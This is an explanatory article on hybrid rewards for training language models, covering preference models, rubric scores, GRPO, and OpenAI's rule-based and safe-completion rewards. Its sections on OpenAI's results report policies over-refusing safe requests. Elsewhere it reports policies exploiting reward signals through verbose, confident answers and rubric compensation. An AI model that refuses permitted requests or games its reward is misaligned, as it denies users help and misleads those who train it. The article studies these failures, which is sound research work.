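# Hybrid rewards: combining explicit criteria with learned preference models

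## What are the two kinds of reward, and why combine them?

A hybrid reward is a training signal for a language model that depends on both whether an answer meets written requirements and how highly a second model, trained on people's choices between answers, rates it. Developers use it late in building a chat model, once the model can already continue text and follow instructions. In this stage, called reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, receives a score, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well.

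For each prompt, the model in training, called the policy, writes several answers, and a scoring procedure gives each one a number, the reward. An optimizer then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. No one has to show the policy a correct answer. During this process it learns only from the reward, so training may erode any quality the reward doesn't measure.

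### A score learned from comparisons

The older kind of reward comes from human choices, which are the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method is practical because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note at the start of their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their running example, a user asks who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma"; the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the rater prefers the second answer. Developers use a large set of such choices to train a preference model (often called a reward model), which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one overall quality score. They usually build it by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its last layer with a small one that outputs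 a single number.

To get from choices to numbers, they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the scores of two answers to the same prompt $x$. The probability that a rater prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

An answer with score 4 should beat one with score 3 about 73% of the time and one with score 0 about 98% of the time. Fitting the model means choosing the parameters that make the choices in the data as probable as possible. Each pair contributes a loss of $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$. The loss is 0.31 if the rater picked the 4 over the 3. If the rater picked the 3, the loss is 1.31 and the scores are corrected more.

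The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 10 to every score therefore leaves every predicted probability unchanged, as Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This means a preference score has no natural zero. Since raters compare answers to the same prompt, a 4 on one prompt may not mean the same as a 4 on another.

### A score from written criteria

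An explicit criterion is a written requirement that someone can check an answer against. A rubric is a list of these criteria for one prompt or one kind of task. Lambert reprints a rubric for a prompt in which a museum curator wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibit. Five of its ten items are tagged "Hard Rule", including one that the answer must list exactly five artifacts. The other five are tagged "Principle", including one that the language should stimulate curiosity. A few lines of code can count words, but a grader has to judge whether the language stimulates curiosity. A grader is a language model instructed to judge whether an answer meets a criterion.

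The checks then have to become one number, the rule score. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses the plainest recipe: the grader returns $v_i = 1$ for a pass and $0$ for a fail on each of $m$ criteria, and the score is the fraction that pass,

$$s(x,y)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i .$$

A response that passes seven of the ten criteria in the museum rubric scores 0.7. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the more general form, a weighted sum, which lets a designer make the number of artifacts count for more than tidy prose. Weights can also be negative. One instruction for writing science rubrics, again from Lambert's book, assigns 1 to 5 points to ordinary criteria and −1 or −2 to common mistakes.

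Unlike a preference score, the fraction has a fixed range, from 0 for failure on every item to 1 for success on every item. This difference causes problems when the two are added.

### From scores to updates

Optimizers for language models seldom use the raw reward. They ask how an answer did relative to some baseline, and the difference is the advantage. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the baseline is the policy's other answers to the same prompt. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers (64 in the original experiments), each gets a reward $r_i$, and

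$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} .$$

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact value depends on which standard deviation is used. The worked figures below use the one that divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of answers in the group.

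If all the answers in a group pass, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update, "however many of those rollouts [sampled answers] were wrong" (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, 2026). Pass-or-fail rules produce such ties easily, while two preference scores are rarely exactly equal. A near-tie can produce a very large advantage because the standard deviation in the denominator is so small. One pass among 64 answers earns about +7.9, against −0.13 for each failure. Lambert describes this as a bias towards prompts with little variation. Some researchers drop the division for that reason, but this weakens the signal from hard prompts where a single attempt succeeded.

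One more term belongs to almost every set-up. Left to itself the policy may wander into strange text that happens to score well, so designers charge it for moving away from the model it started as:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own answers. If the policy is twice as likely as the starting model to write an answer, that answer contributes $\log 2$, about 0.69. An answer that the starting model would almost never have written contributes far more. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this drift is penalized. Most RLHF implementations in 2026 include this penalty, according to Lambert. Earlier implementations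 subtracted it from the reward token by token. *DeepSeekMath* moved it into the loss, so under GRPO the advantages depend only on the reward.

### One prompt, four answers

For example, suppose the policy writes four answers to the prompt "Explain in at most 80 words why the sky is blue", and the word limit is the only explicit criterion.

| Answer | Description | Preference score | Rule score | Advantage from preference score alone | Advantage from rule score alone |
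|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 words, vivid and thorough | 4 | 0 | +1.26 | −1 |
| B | 75 words, clear and complete | 3 | 1 | +0.63 | +1 |
| C | 20 words, correct but bare | 1 | 1 | −0.63 | +1 |
| D | 140 words, rambling and muddled | 0 | 0 | −1.26 | −1 |

If the preference score is the whole reward, training reinforces A most strongly, even though A breaks the user's instruction. If the rule score is the whole reward, training reinforces B and C equally, so the policy has no incentive to prefer a real explanation to a bare one. It also learns to avoid A exactly as much as D. Most users would want B, but neither score alone ranks it above all the others.

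The example assumes that the grader is correct and that the preference model missed the word limit. The first assumption is safe for a word count but much less safe for other criteria. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* that graders passed wrong answers from their own model family at rates of up to 50%, even on objective criteria. The second assumption may not hold, because the limit is in the prompt, and A would have scored lower if the raters behind the training data had counted words. The case for a separate rule depends on raters not counting words, or on the preference model not learning to penalize extra length when they did.

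### What each signal leaves out

Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. It is convenient because raters can choose the kinder or better-paced answer without anyone defining kindness or pace. But the preference model learns to reward whatever the chosen answers had in common, so if raters tended to choose long, confident answers, it rewards length and confidence for their own sake. Lambert cites verbose, self-assured answers that score well without being more helpful as a standard example of training gone too far, and Shan and Shao make the same point about length and formatting. Preference models are also harder to correct than rubrics. A developer who decides that the language model should stop opening with flattery can add a line to a rubric, but has to collect new comparisons to retrain a preference model.

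A rubric is also easy to inspect, since anyone can see which items an answer failed. Its weakness is that an answer earns nothing for qualities the rubric leaves out, which matters more when users leave more of their expectations unstated. In ResearchRubrics, a benchmark for long research reports that Chen and colleagues discuss, 39.4% of the criteria cover expectations that users have but never state. People can evidently write such expectations down, but producing the benchmark's criteria, just over 2,500 in total, took over 2,800 hours of human work, or roughly an hour each.

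Other evidence suggests that a list of criteria can't capture some kinds of quality. On the legal tasks of JudgmentBench, also in Chen and colleagues' survey, scoring by rubric recovered the quality ranking of answers with a rank correlation of 0.150, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Pairwise comparison reached 0.908. These figures compare two ways of judging, and a trained preference model, which only approximates pairwise comparisons, might do much worse than 0.908.

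Gupta and colleagues (2025) prove that for any finite, fixed set of criteria, there is a possible true reward that has zero correlation with the rubric's score. Chen and colleagues use this result both to argue that single-number rewards must fail and to show a limit of fixed rubrics. Only the second use is sound, because the theorem is about fixed criteria. The theorem also describes only the worst case, so it doesn't establish whether any real user's wishes are uncorrelated with the rubric's score.

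*Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), another survey, says that learned reward models can express complicated human aims but are hard to control during optimization, while hand-written rules are often too narrow for what people want. On this view, the argument for using both signals is that they fail in different places. But they also share some failures. Chen and colleagues report in their survey that preference models cannot reliably tell excellent answers from merely good ones, and that rubrics have the same problem once the best answers all pass. Combining the scores has no obvious benefit in those cases.

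Developers have nonetheless moved towards written criteria. Shan and Shao find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of several large production models, including DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5, though the reports only partly document the practice. Step-Audio-R1.5, a speech model in their survey, combines the two kinds of reward in roughly the way the argument above implies. Rubrics cover required content, consistency of persona and whether the model still follows instructions from earlier turns, while preference comparisons cover tone and naturalness.

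### Adding, gating, conditioning, and the different case of routing

Adding sums the preference score and a weighted rule score, as OpenAI did with its rule-based rewards for safety. Gating reduces or removes the credit an answer gets from its preference score if the answer fails the rule, while constraining maximizes the preference score subject to a minimum rule score. Conditioning gives the preference model the written criteria along with the prompt and answer, and the model returns a single score that is meant to take the criteria into account.

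The same ways of combining scores also appear inside the rubric, where they combine individual criteria. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* sorts them into weighted sums, structured schemes in which one criterion (typically safety) can veto the rest, and schemes where a judge reads the whole list and gives one grade. These methods compute a rule score, but a hybrid reward also needs a preference model or a substitute for one. Many experiments use substitutes, such as a prompted judge that gives one overall grade in place of the preference model, or a program that checks a final answer in place of the rubric.

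Routing differs from combining rewards because a router sends each prompt to only one kind of reward. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, problems with a definite answer went to an automatic checker and open-ended questions went to a rubric, and the mixture beat either reward alone. This suggests routing helps cover more kinds of task, but each answer got only one score, so the experiment didn't test what happens when two scores disagree. For the blue-sky prompt, a router would have to use the scores from only one of the table's last two columns. The policy would then learn either to write A, which is over the limit, or to write B and C without distinguishing between them.

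## How does adding rule scores to a preference model's score work?

The simplest hybrid is a sum. The designer picks a number $w$, the balancing weight, and the reward becomes

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{pref}}(x,y) + w\,s(x,y),$$

where $r_{\text{pref}}$ is the preference score and $s$ is the rule score. In the blue-sky example, A (vivid, but over the word limit) keeps its 4 and D keeps its 0 whatever the weight, because both fail the rule. B, the clear answer within the limit, gets $3+w$, and the bare answer C gets $1+w$. B overtakes A once $w$ exceeds 1. C overtakes A only once $w$ exceeds 3.

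Whether the weight should be above or below 3 depends on the user. Someone who would like a short answer but doesn't need one is probably better served by A than by C, and a weight of 2 gives the order B, A, C, D. Someone filling a caption box that cuts off at 80 words can't use A, so the weight should be above 3. B and C both pass the rule, so their order depends only on the preference model's scores, whatever the weight.

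The weight is an exchange rate between rule-breaking and appeal, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a rough meaning. With $w=1$, an answer that breaks the rule still wins if the preference model predicts that more than 73% of raters would choose it over the compliant one. With $w=3$ the figure is 95%. A larger weight makes exceptions rarer, but a big enough lead in preference can always buy one. (All this assumes that the preference scores are on the scale the designer had in mind, which is often false.)

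Ranking B first is also not enough to train the policy away from A, whose advantage may still be positive.

| Answer | Total at $w=2$ | Advantage | Total at $w=5$ | Advantage | Total at $w=20$ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: over the limit, vivid | 4 | +0.53 | 4 | −0.17 | 4 | −0.79 |
| B: within the limit, clear | 5 | +1.07 | 8 | +1.18 | 23 | +1.09 |
| C: within the limit, bare | 3 | 0 | 6 | +0.51 | 21 | +0.89 |
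| D: over the limit, muddled | 0 | −1.60 | 0 | −1.52 | 0 | −1.19 |

At $w=2$ the update makes both A and B more likely. The average of the four totals is $2 + w/2$, so A stays above it until $w$ passes 4. The problem partly corrects itself, because the average rises as the policy writes more answers like B, and A then falls below it. A huge weight would put A below the average from the start, but at $w=20$ B's advantage is only 0.20 above C's, compared with 1.07 at $w=2$, so training does little to encourage a real explanation.

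A designer can read the thresholds off a table when there is one rule and four answers. Choosing the weights is harder in a real system, which has dozens of rules and thousands of prompts.

### Equal weights in Sparrow

DeepMind's dialogue model Sparrow used an early version of the sum. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes 23 rules for the model, such as "Do not offer financial advice". Paid participants tried to get the model to break one named rule at a time, then marked whether they had succeeded. The team collected 14,576 of these dialogues and used such ratings to train a classifier that estimates the probability that a given rule was broken, so the rule score came from a trained model rather than a prompted grader. The reward was the preference score plus the average rule score, minus a small penalty for length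 and a large one for bad formatting. Because the two scores had different ranges, the team rescaled each by its running mean and standard deviation, then weighted them equally instead of fitting the weights. After training on the preference score alone, raters chose the model's answers far more often, but the model also broke more rules. Adding the rule scores reduced violations, as did training on adversarial questions, and doing both gave the lowest rate. The finished system, which also wrote eight candidate answers and picked one by multiplying the scores instead of adding them, broke the targeted rule in 8% of probing conversations.

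### How OpenAI fitted the weights

OpenAI used a related idea in GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), a GPT-4 classifier graded some of the policy's answers against a rubric and supplied an extra reward for refusing harmful requests and for answering requests known to be safe. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a fuller method, which includes a procedure for choosing the weights. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* reports that the company has used the technique since GPT-4's launch, including to train GPT-4o mini.

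The method was designed to address problems with human safety data. In one of the team's experiments, some annotators ranking answers about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. Correcting such a bias often requires relabelling the data or collecting more. The team therefore kept human comparisons for helpfulness and used written rules for safety.

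Their preference model was "helpful-only", meaning that its training comparisons ranked answers only by usefulness and included no unsafe requests. Such a model learns almost nothing about how to score answers to a request for bomb-making instructions, so the rule score has to supply that part of the reward.

The team assembled about 6,700 safety-relevant conversations. Some ended in an unsafe request. Others ended in a request that only looked unsafe, such as one to classify a piece of hateful text. A written policy assigned each to one of three response types:

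- A *hard refusal*, for instance of criminal advice, gives a brief apology and says that the model can't help.
- A *soft refusal*, for users who talk of harming themselves, acknowledges the user's emotional state before declining.
- *Comply* means answering as helpfully as possible.

An automatic labeller sorted the training prompts. Human labels disagreed with it on about 15% of the prompts it marked "comply" and 10% of those it marked for hard refusal. On a mislabelled prompt, the rule score can push the policy toward the wrong kind of response even if the grader makes no mistakes, because the grader is applying the rules for a different kind of request.

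Mu and colleagues broke the policy into 21 yes-or-no statements about an answer, called propositions, such as "Response contains a short apology" or a statement that the response criticizes the user's request or values. A language model grader had the policy and a few examples in its prompt and could reply only "yes" or "no". The team used the probability of "yes" as the score, so a doubtful case might get 0.6 instead of the 0 or 1 of a pass-or-fail rule. They had found that language models were more accurate on narrow questions like these than when rating a whole answer against a long policy.

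The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand and used them to tune the grader's prompts. The rule score relied on no other human labels. On those answers, the largest grader agreed with the human labels 93.6% of the time on average, and the smallest 43.8%. The largest grader's accuracy fell to 82.9% when judging whether an answer fully complied with the request, which is arguably the hardest of the questions and the one closest to overall quality.

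The propositions also fed five broader classes, from "ideal" down to "disallowed", and the probability of each class became a further input. Hard refusals had 20 inputs in all, soft refusals 23 and "comply" prompts 18. Writing $\phi_i$ for the inputs, the total reward for a prompt $p$ and an answer $c$ was

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c).$$

$R_{\text{rm}}$ is the helpful-only preference score. Each input has its own weight, which can be negative, so a judgmental tone can lower the reward and an apology can raise it.

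To find the weights, the team needed sets of answers in a known order, so they had a helpful-only model write answers to specification. For a request that called for a hard refusal, it wrote one perfect refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults (such as a lecture or an abrupt change of subject) and one answer that contained the forbidden material. The content policy determined the order, so no one had to rank the answers. Automatic filters, including the same graders, checked that each answer had the intended traits, and the model tried again if it didn't. The perfect answers also served as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the stage before reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained learns to imitate good answers.

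**Fitting.** For each pair in which the policy ranks answer $c_a$ above answer $c_b$, the weights incur a hinge loss:

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_a)\big).$$

The loss is zero if the better answer leads by at least one point, and otherwise equals the shortfall. The preference model stays fixed, and only the $w_i$ change.

In the blue-sky example, suppose the designer wants the order B, A, C, D. The pair B over A has a loss of $\max(0,\,2-w)$, which pushes the weight up to 2. The pair A over C has a loss of $\max(0,\,w-2)$, which pushes it down to 2. Every other pair is at least a point apart for any weight of zero or more, so the fitted weight is exactly 2. If the designer instead wants every answer within the limit to beat every answer over it, C has to lead A by a full point, so the weight must be at least 4. The designer chooses the order, and the fit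 finds the weight needed to produce it with this particular preference model.

The hinge loss also keeps the rule weights from growing larger than necessary. Under the logarithmic loss used to train preference models, a wider gap between two answers always lowers the loss slightly, so the weights would keep growing. The hinge loss stops falling once the gap reaches one point. Mu and colleagues also added a penalty on large weights, and set it as high as they could without increasing errors on held-out answers. The reason, according to OpenAI, is that the preference score should still be able to guide matters such as writing style.

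With about twenty weights to find, the fit takes a couple of minutes on an ordinary laptop. Around 300 prompts per category were enough.

Because reinforcement learning is expensive, the team first tested whether the total reward ranked held-out synthetic answers correctly. The helpful-only preference score alone did not separate perfect refusals from bad refusals or forbidden content. With the rule score added, a flawed answer outranked the ideal one in 0.28% of comparisons for hard refusals, 0.51% for soft refusals and 1.52% for "comply" prompts. With the smallest grader, the "comply" figure was 32.67%. The low rates look slightly better than they should, because the graders had helped filter the test answers. Those answers were also written to a specification, and a policy in training may produce kinds of answer that nobody specified.

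### What the trained policies did

Mu and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which predates GRPO and takes its baseline from a second network that learns to predict the reward. They compared three policies, each about the size of GPT-4. The first learned from helpful-only data. The second also learned from human safety comparisons, which annotators made by rating four answers to each safety prompt from 1 to 7. The third was trained on the sum of the rule scores and the preference model's score. Members of the research team then judged the answers without knowing which policy had produced them.

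| Policy | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only preference score | 93.64% | 98.13% | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100.00% | 84.70% | 91.7 |
| Preference score plus fitted rules | 97.27% | 97.01% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it is low if either one is low. For example, a policy that refused everything would score zero.

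The clearest result is the drop in over-refusal, which means refusing a request that the policy should have answered. The policy trained on human safety data refused about 15% of safe requests, and the one trained on the sum refused 3%. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in a baseball game. The policy trained on human safety data apologizes and declines, while the policy trained on the sum answers the question. The sum's lead over helpful-only training is much less certain, at 1.3 points of F1 with a standard error of 0.7 or 0.8 on each score.

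F1 also gives safety and helpfulness equal weight, which may not match a developer's priorities. The policy trained on human safety data produced no disallowed content in this test. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the policy trained on the summed scores avoided disallowed content 96.0% of the time, compared with 99.8% for the policy trained on human data and 69.3% for the helpful-only policy. A company concerned mainly with avoiding disallowed content could reasonably choose the human data and accept the extra refusals. The case for the rules is strongest for a developer who wants most of the safety with fewer refusals of harmless requests.

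A better human-data baseline might also have narrowed the gap. The baseline's first version refused every safe request in the evaluation set. The team traced this to the comparisons, in which only a third of the safe prompts had a refusal among the low-ranked answers. As a result, refusals won three times as often as they lost in the preference model's training set. Safety data made up only 1% of that set, but it was still enough to cause the problem. The baseline in the table comes from a repaired dataset, in which the team had swapped a refusal into the low-ranked answers for every safe prompt. The episode still shows an advantage of adding rule scores. A rule against refusing safe requests directly lowers the score of every such refusal, so the penalty doesn't depend on the preference model inferring the rule from balanced examples.

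Adding rule scores doesn't seem to have reduced general ability much. The three policies scored within about two points of one another on four standard benchmarks. The policy trained on the summed score differed most from the helpful-only policy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where it scored 74.4% and the helpful-only policy scored 75.9%.

### Taking the sum apart

Mu and colleagues ran their ablations, which removed or changed one part at a time, on a much smaller policy. The scores came from the trained graders' own judgments. In most rows of the paper's table of raw results, the safety and over-refusal headings contradict the text and appear to be swapped, so the labels below follow the text.

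| Training set-up | Without disallowed content | Safe requests answered | F1 | Refusals in ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only preference score | 84.9% | 95.6% | 89.9 | 0.0% |
| With human safety data | 99.3% | 75.3% | 85.7 | 93.8% |
| Preference score plus fitted rules | 94.5% | 93.7% | 94.1 | 76.7% |
| Rules alone on safety prompts | 94.1% | 91.3% | 92.7 | 74.4% |
| Human-safety preference model plus rules | 96.2% | 91.7% | 93.9 | 83.5% |
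| Hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 93.1 | 2.9% |
| Hand-set weights, ten times larger | 98.6% | 87.7% | 92.9 | 67.5% |
| Ideal examples, no rule score | 89.2% | 95.6% | 92.3 | 0.0% |
| Rule score, no ideal examples | 95.8% | 88.8% | 92.2 | 61.7% |

The most relevant run for hybrids used only the rules on safety prompts, without the preference score. Safety barely changed, and the share of safe requests the policy answered fell by 2.4 points. F1 fell by 1.4, with standard errors of 0.8 and 0.9. The preference score may therefore help, but not by much. A small effect isn't surprising, because the rules include a proposition about whether the answer is complete and accurate, and the policy was still learning from the preference score on all its other prompts.

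Adding rules made a larger difference when the preference model was bad. The preference model with human safety data scored refusals too highly, and the policy trained with it answered only 75.3% of safe requests. Adding the rule score raised that to 91.7% but lowered safety by about three points. With a preference model built on outdated safety data, adding the rule score raised the share of safe requests answered from 80.1% to 90.8%, improved safety slightly, and increased refusals in the ideal style from none to 75.2%. The rule weights are fitted to a fixed preference model, so they can offset that model's particular bias. The best practical argument for adding the scores seems to be that a team with a flawed preference model can correct a known fault without collecting new comparisons.

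Part of the improvement over helpful-only training came from supervised examples of ideal answers. Without a rule score, these examples raised F1 from 89.9 to 92.3, more than half of the total gain. The rule score without the examples gave 92.2. But the policy learned to refuse in the right style only in runs with a rule score or human safety data, so the supervised examples alone were evidently not enough for that.

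**Fitted against hand-set weights.** The hand-set weights were 1 for an ideal answer, ⅓ for one with minor style faults, −⅓ for an unacceptable or illogical one, and −1 for one with disallowed content. A second run used ten times these values. The fitted weights gave a higher F1 than either hand-set version, by 1.0 and 1.2 points, but differences that small are within the noise. The difference in refusal style was much larger, with 76.7% of refusals having the ideal form under the fitted weights and 2.9% under the smaller hand-set ones.

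The gaps between rule scores may explain this, although the team didn't test that explanation. Under the smaller weights, a perfect refusal scores two-thirds of a point higher than one with a minor fault, such as citing a safety policy. A longer refusal with such a fault still gets the higher total if the helpful-only preference model scores it higher by more than that. Disallowed content scores two points below a perfect refusal, and that gap was evidently large enough in most cases. Multiplying the weights by ten widens both gaps, so refusal style recovers to 67.5%, but the policy refuses more safe requests.

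The comparison isn't entirely even, because the hand-set runs put weights only on the five classes, while the fit could also use individual propositions, and the team tried only two scales for the hand-set weights. A designer who had tried three or four times the base weights might have done about as well as the fit. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely using rubric scores and no preference model, gives some support to setting weights by hand. Across three models, one fixed set of weights did about as well as weights that a judge model generated for each task.

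Besides the weights, the mix of training prompts and the size of the grader also affect the balance, so two projects with identical weights could end up with quite different policies. When Mu and colleagues changed the proportion of hard-refusal prompts to "comply" prompts, the policy moved along the same trade-off between safety and over-refusal. Soft refusals were poor in style until the team raised the number of soft-refusal prompts from about a quarter of the number of "comply" prompts to roughly the same number. A larger grader reduced over-refusal while leaving safety about constant, which fits the earlier finding that small graders make most of their errors on safe requests.

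### How far the results reach

The evaluation partly reuses the training signal. Its automated scores come from the same propositions that rewarded the policy, converted to yes or no at a threshold, but it uses different prompts and omits the fitted weights. If the grader wrongly accepts some kind of refusal, training encourages that refusal and the evaluation counts it as a success. The main comparison has outside support, because human judges ranked the three policies in the same order as the automated scores on both safety and over-refusal. Two other automated tools, including Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 2, also produced this order on the WildChat prompts, though the gaps were narrower with Llama Guard 2. The ablations have no such support. The 76.7% for refusal style is the figure most vulnerable to this problem, because it measures how often answers satisfy the graders that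 trained the policy to write them.

A bigger limitation for hybrid rewards in general is that these rules were about refusals. It is fairly easy to check whether an answer apologizes, lectures or declines. The tests measured safety, over-refusal and benchmark scores, but didn't ask raters whether they liked the policy's ordinary answers as much as before, so they can't establish whether the preference score still kept those answers good after the rule scores were added. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that explicit rules are harder to write for something like a good essay. They propose using a rule to forbid slang and human preferences to encourage coherence, but leave this to future work.

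Researchers have since used summed rewards for such open-ended tasks, mostly without the fitting step. *AutoRule* (2025) adds the average rule score to the preference score with no balancing weight. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, has no preference model and uses weights set by hand: 0.5 for a rubric score, 0.2 each for format and citations, and 0.1 for how the agent searches. The rubric score is itself a weighted sum, with each item weighted by its importance.

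*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) comes closer to the original idea, combining rubric scores, a global quality score and code checks. The global score appears to come from a prompted judge used in place of a trained preference model. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward picks the best of several answers, the rubric alone scored 77.0, the global score alone 80.0, and the two together 84.7. Adding code checks raised that to 85.1. Much like OpenAI's error-rate check, this tests the reward before any training, but it covers general chat and not just refusals.

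Summing can also fail badly on open-ended work. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a policy trained on summed rubric scores for medical consultations covered more of the required content, but the appropriateness of its answers fell by 28 points. OpenAI has moved away from the sharp line that its 2024 rules drew between refusing and complying. Its newer reward, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), penalizes unsafe output by severity and gives credit for partial or indirect help.

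## What changes when a rule is a gate or a multiplier instead of added points?

When points are added, an answer can break a rule and make up the lost points elsewhere, which researchers call compensation. With a weight of 2 in the blue-sky example, the vivid 150-word answer A beats the bare 20-word answer C by 4 to 3. A loses two points for breaking the word limit but leads by three on preference. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes compensation within a rubric, where answers miss a critical criterion but recover the reward by satisfying easier ones. Adding is still the default way to combine rubric scores, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), so a typical rubric reward allows compensation.

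Letting a high preference score make up for a broken rule is a problem only when the rule is strict, as with the caption box that cuts off at 80 words. In that case, giving the rule a larger weight makes this happen less often but doesn't rule it out.

*FACES* (2026), a project on emotional-support conversations, compared summed scores with gates on a fixed set of candidate answers. Of the answers in the top quarter by summed score, 2.4% were critical failures. When the scores for support strategy and final outcome acted as gates instead, there were none. Even a rate of 2.4% matters, because optimizing for the summed score rewards these failures and makes them more common.

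### Multiplying the scores

The simplest gate multiplies the preference score by a pass-or-fail rule score. In the example, A gets $4\times 0=0$, B gets 3, C gets 1 and D gets 0, so B wins. A would still get 0 if it were more vivid.

Multiplication is risky because preference scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to all of them wouldn't change the advantages from a summed reward, but it changes the products to 0, 13, 11 and 0. C's advantage rises from 0 to +0.83, not far below B's +1.16, so training now favours the better explanation only slightly. Subtracting 2 from every score is worse. The preference scores become 2, 1, −1 and −2, and the products become 0, 1, −1 and 0, so C gets the lowest reward of the four even though it follows the rule. A designer who wants to multiply therefore has to map the preference score onto a range that starts at zero or above, and the choice of starting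 point implicitly sets how much the preference score counts relative to the rule.

A gate can also be written as a sum with a large enough penalty. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out banking tasks, defines its rubric reward as

$$r = G\,\frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$, $w_i$ is that criterion's weight, and $G$ is 1 only if the answer meets every mandatory requirement. Part of the benchmark's code instead subtracts 1 for each failed mandatory criterion and raises any negative result to zero. The two recipes always agree, because the weighted fraction never exceeds 1 and a penalty of 1 wipes it out. The equivalence depends on that upper limit, which a raw preference score doesn't have. It also depends on the floor at zero. Without it, failing answers would keep their order, and the better of two failures would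 still earn more.

### OpenAI's product of helpfulness and safety

OpenAI used a multiplied reward to train GPT-5, in both its reasoning and its chat versions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* gives the formula for a safety-related prompt:

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i .$$

Two reward models each take the prompt and the final answer and output a score between 0 and 1. The safety score $s_i$ is 1 for an answer that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline or minor one. The helpfulness score $h_i$ is high if the answer does what the user asked or serves the user's interests in another way, such as by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives.

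Suppose a user asks how car thieves work. OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of well-known methods but forbids actionable instructions. The scores below are invented to illustrate the formula.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Overview with one detail too many | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Overview within the policy | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
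| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

The instructions get zero reward, and making them clearer would not change that. In general, an extra point of helpfulness adds $s_i$ points of reward, so the more unsafe an answer is, the weaker the incentive to improve it. In a sum, extra helpfulness adds the same reward however dangerous the answer is.

The second row shows that when a multiplier can take intermediate values, a gain in one score can still make up for a loss in the other. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the two scores trade off in proportions instead of points. Here a 33% gain in helpfulness outweighs a 20% loss of safety. Only a safety score of exactly zero works as a veto. Whether the policy drifts towards answers with one detail too many depends on how much the safety model lowers the score for small violations.

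In the last row, a refusal that helps nobody scores almost as badly as dangerous instructions, because the product is near zero if either factor is. This discourages over-refusal, but it leaves little difference between the scores of a useless answer and a harmful one. A good refusal of a plainly malicious request has to score well above zero, which the formula allows because OpenAI gives credit for indirect help.

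The safety factor comes closest to an explicit criterion. Each prompt belongs to a category, such as illicit behaviour or privacy, and each category has a written specification of what is safe. A model applies the specification and returns a grade instead of a list of checks. The helpfulness factor is a holistic score that OpenAI defines in words. OpenAI doesn't say whether human comparisons went into training it, so it may not be a learned preference model. Multiplying the two factors still shows how a written policy can gate a general quality score, whatever the source of that score.

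In a controlled experiment, OpenAI trained two models with a setup like that of its o4-mini reasoning model. Both had the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training. OpenAI trained one with the older method, which teaches a model to comply or refuse depending on the request, and the other with safe-completion. It then took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, sampled four answers to each prompt from each model, and had a reasoning model grade the answers.

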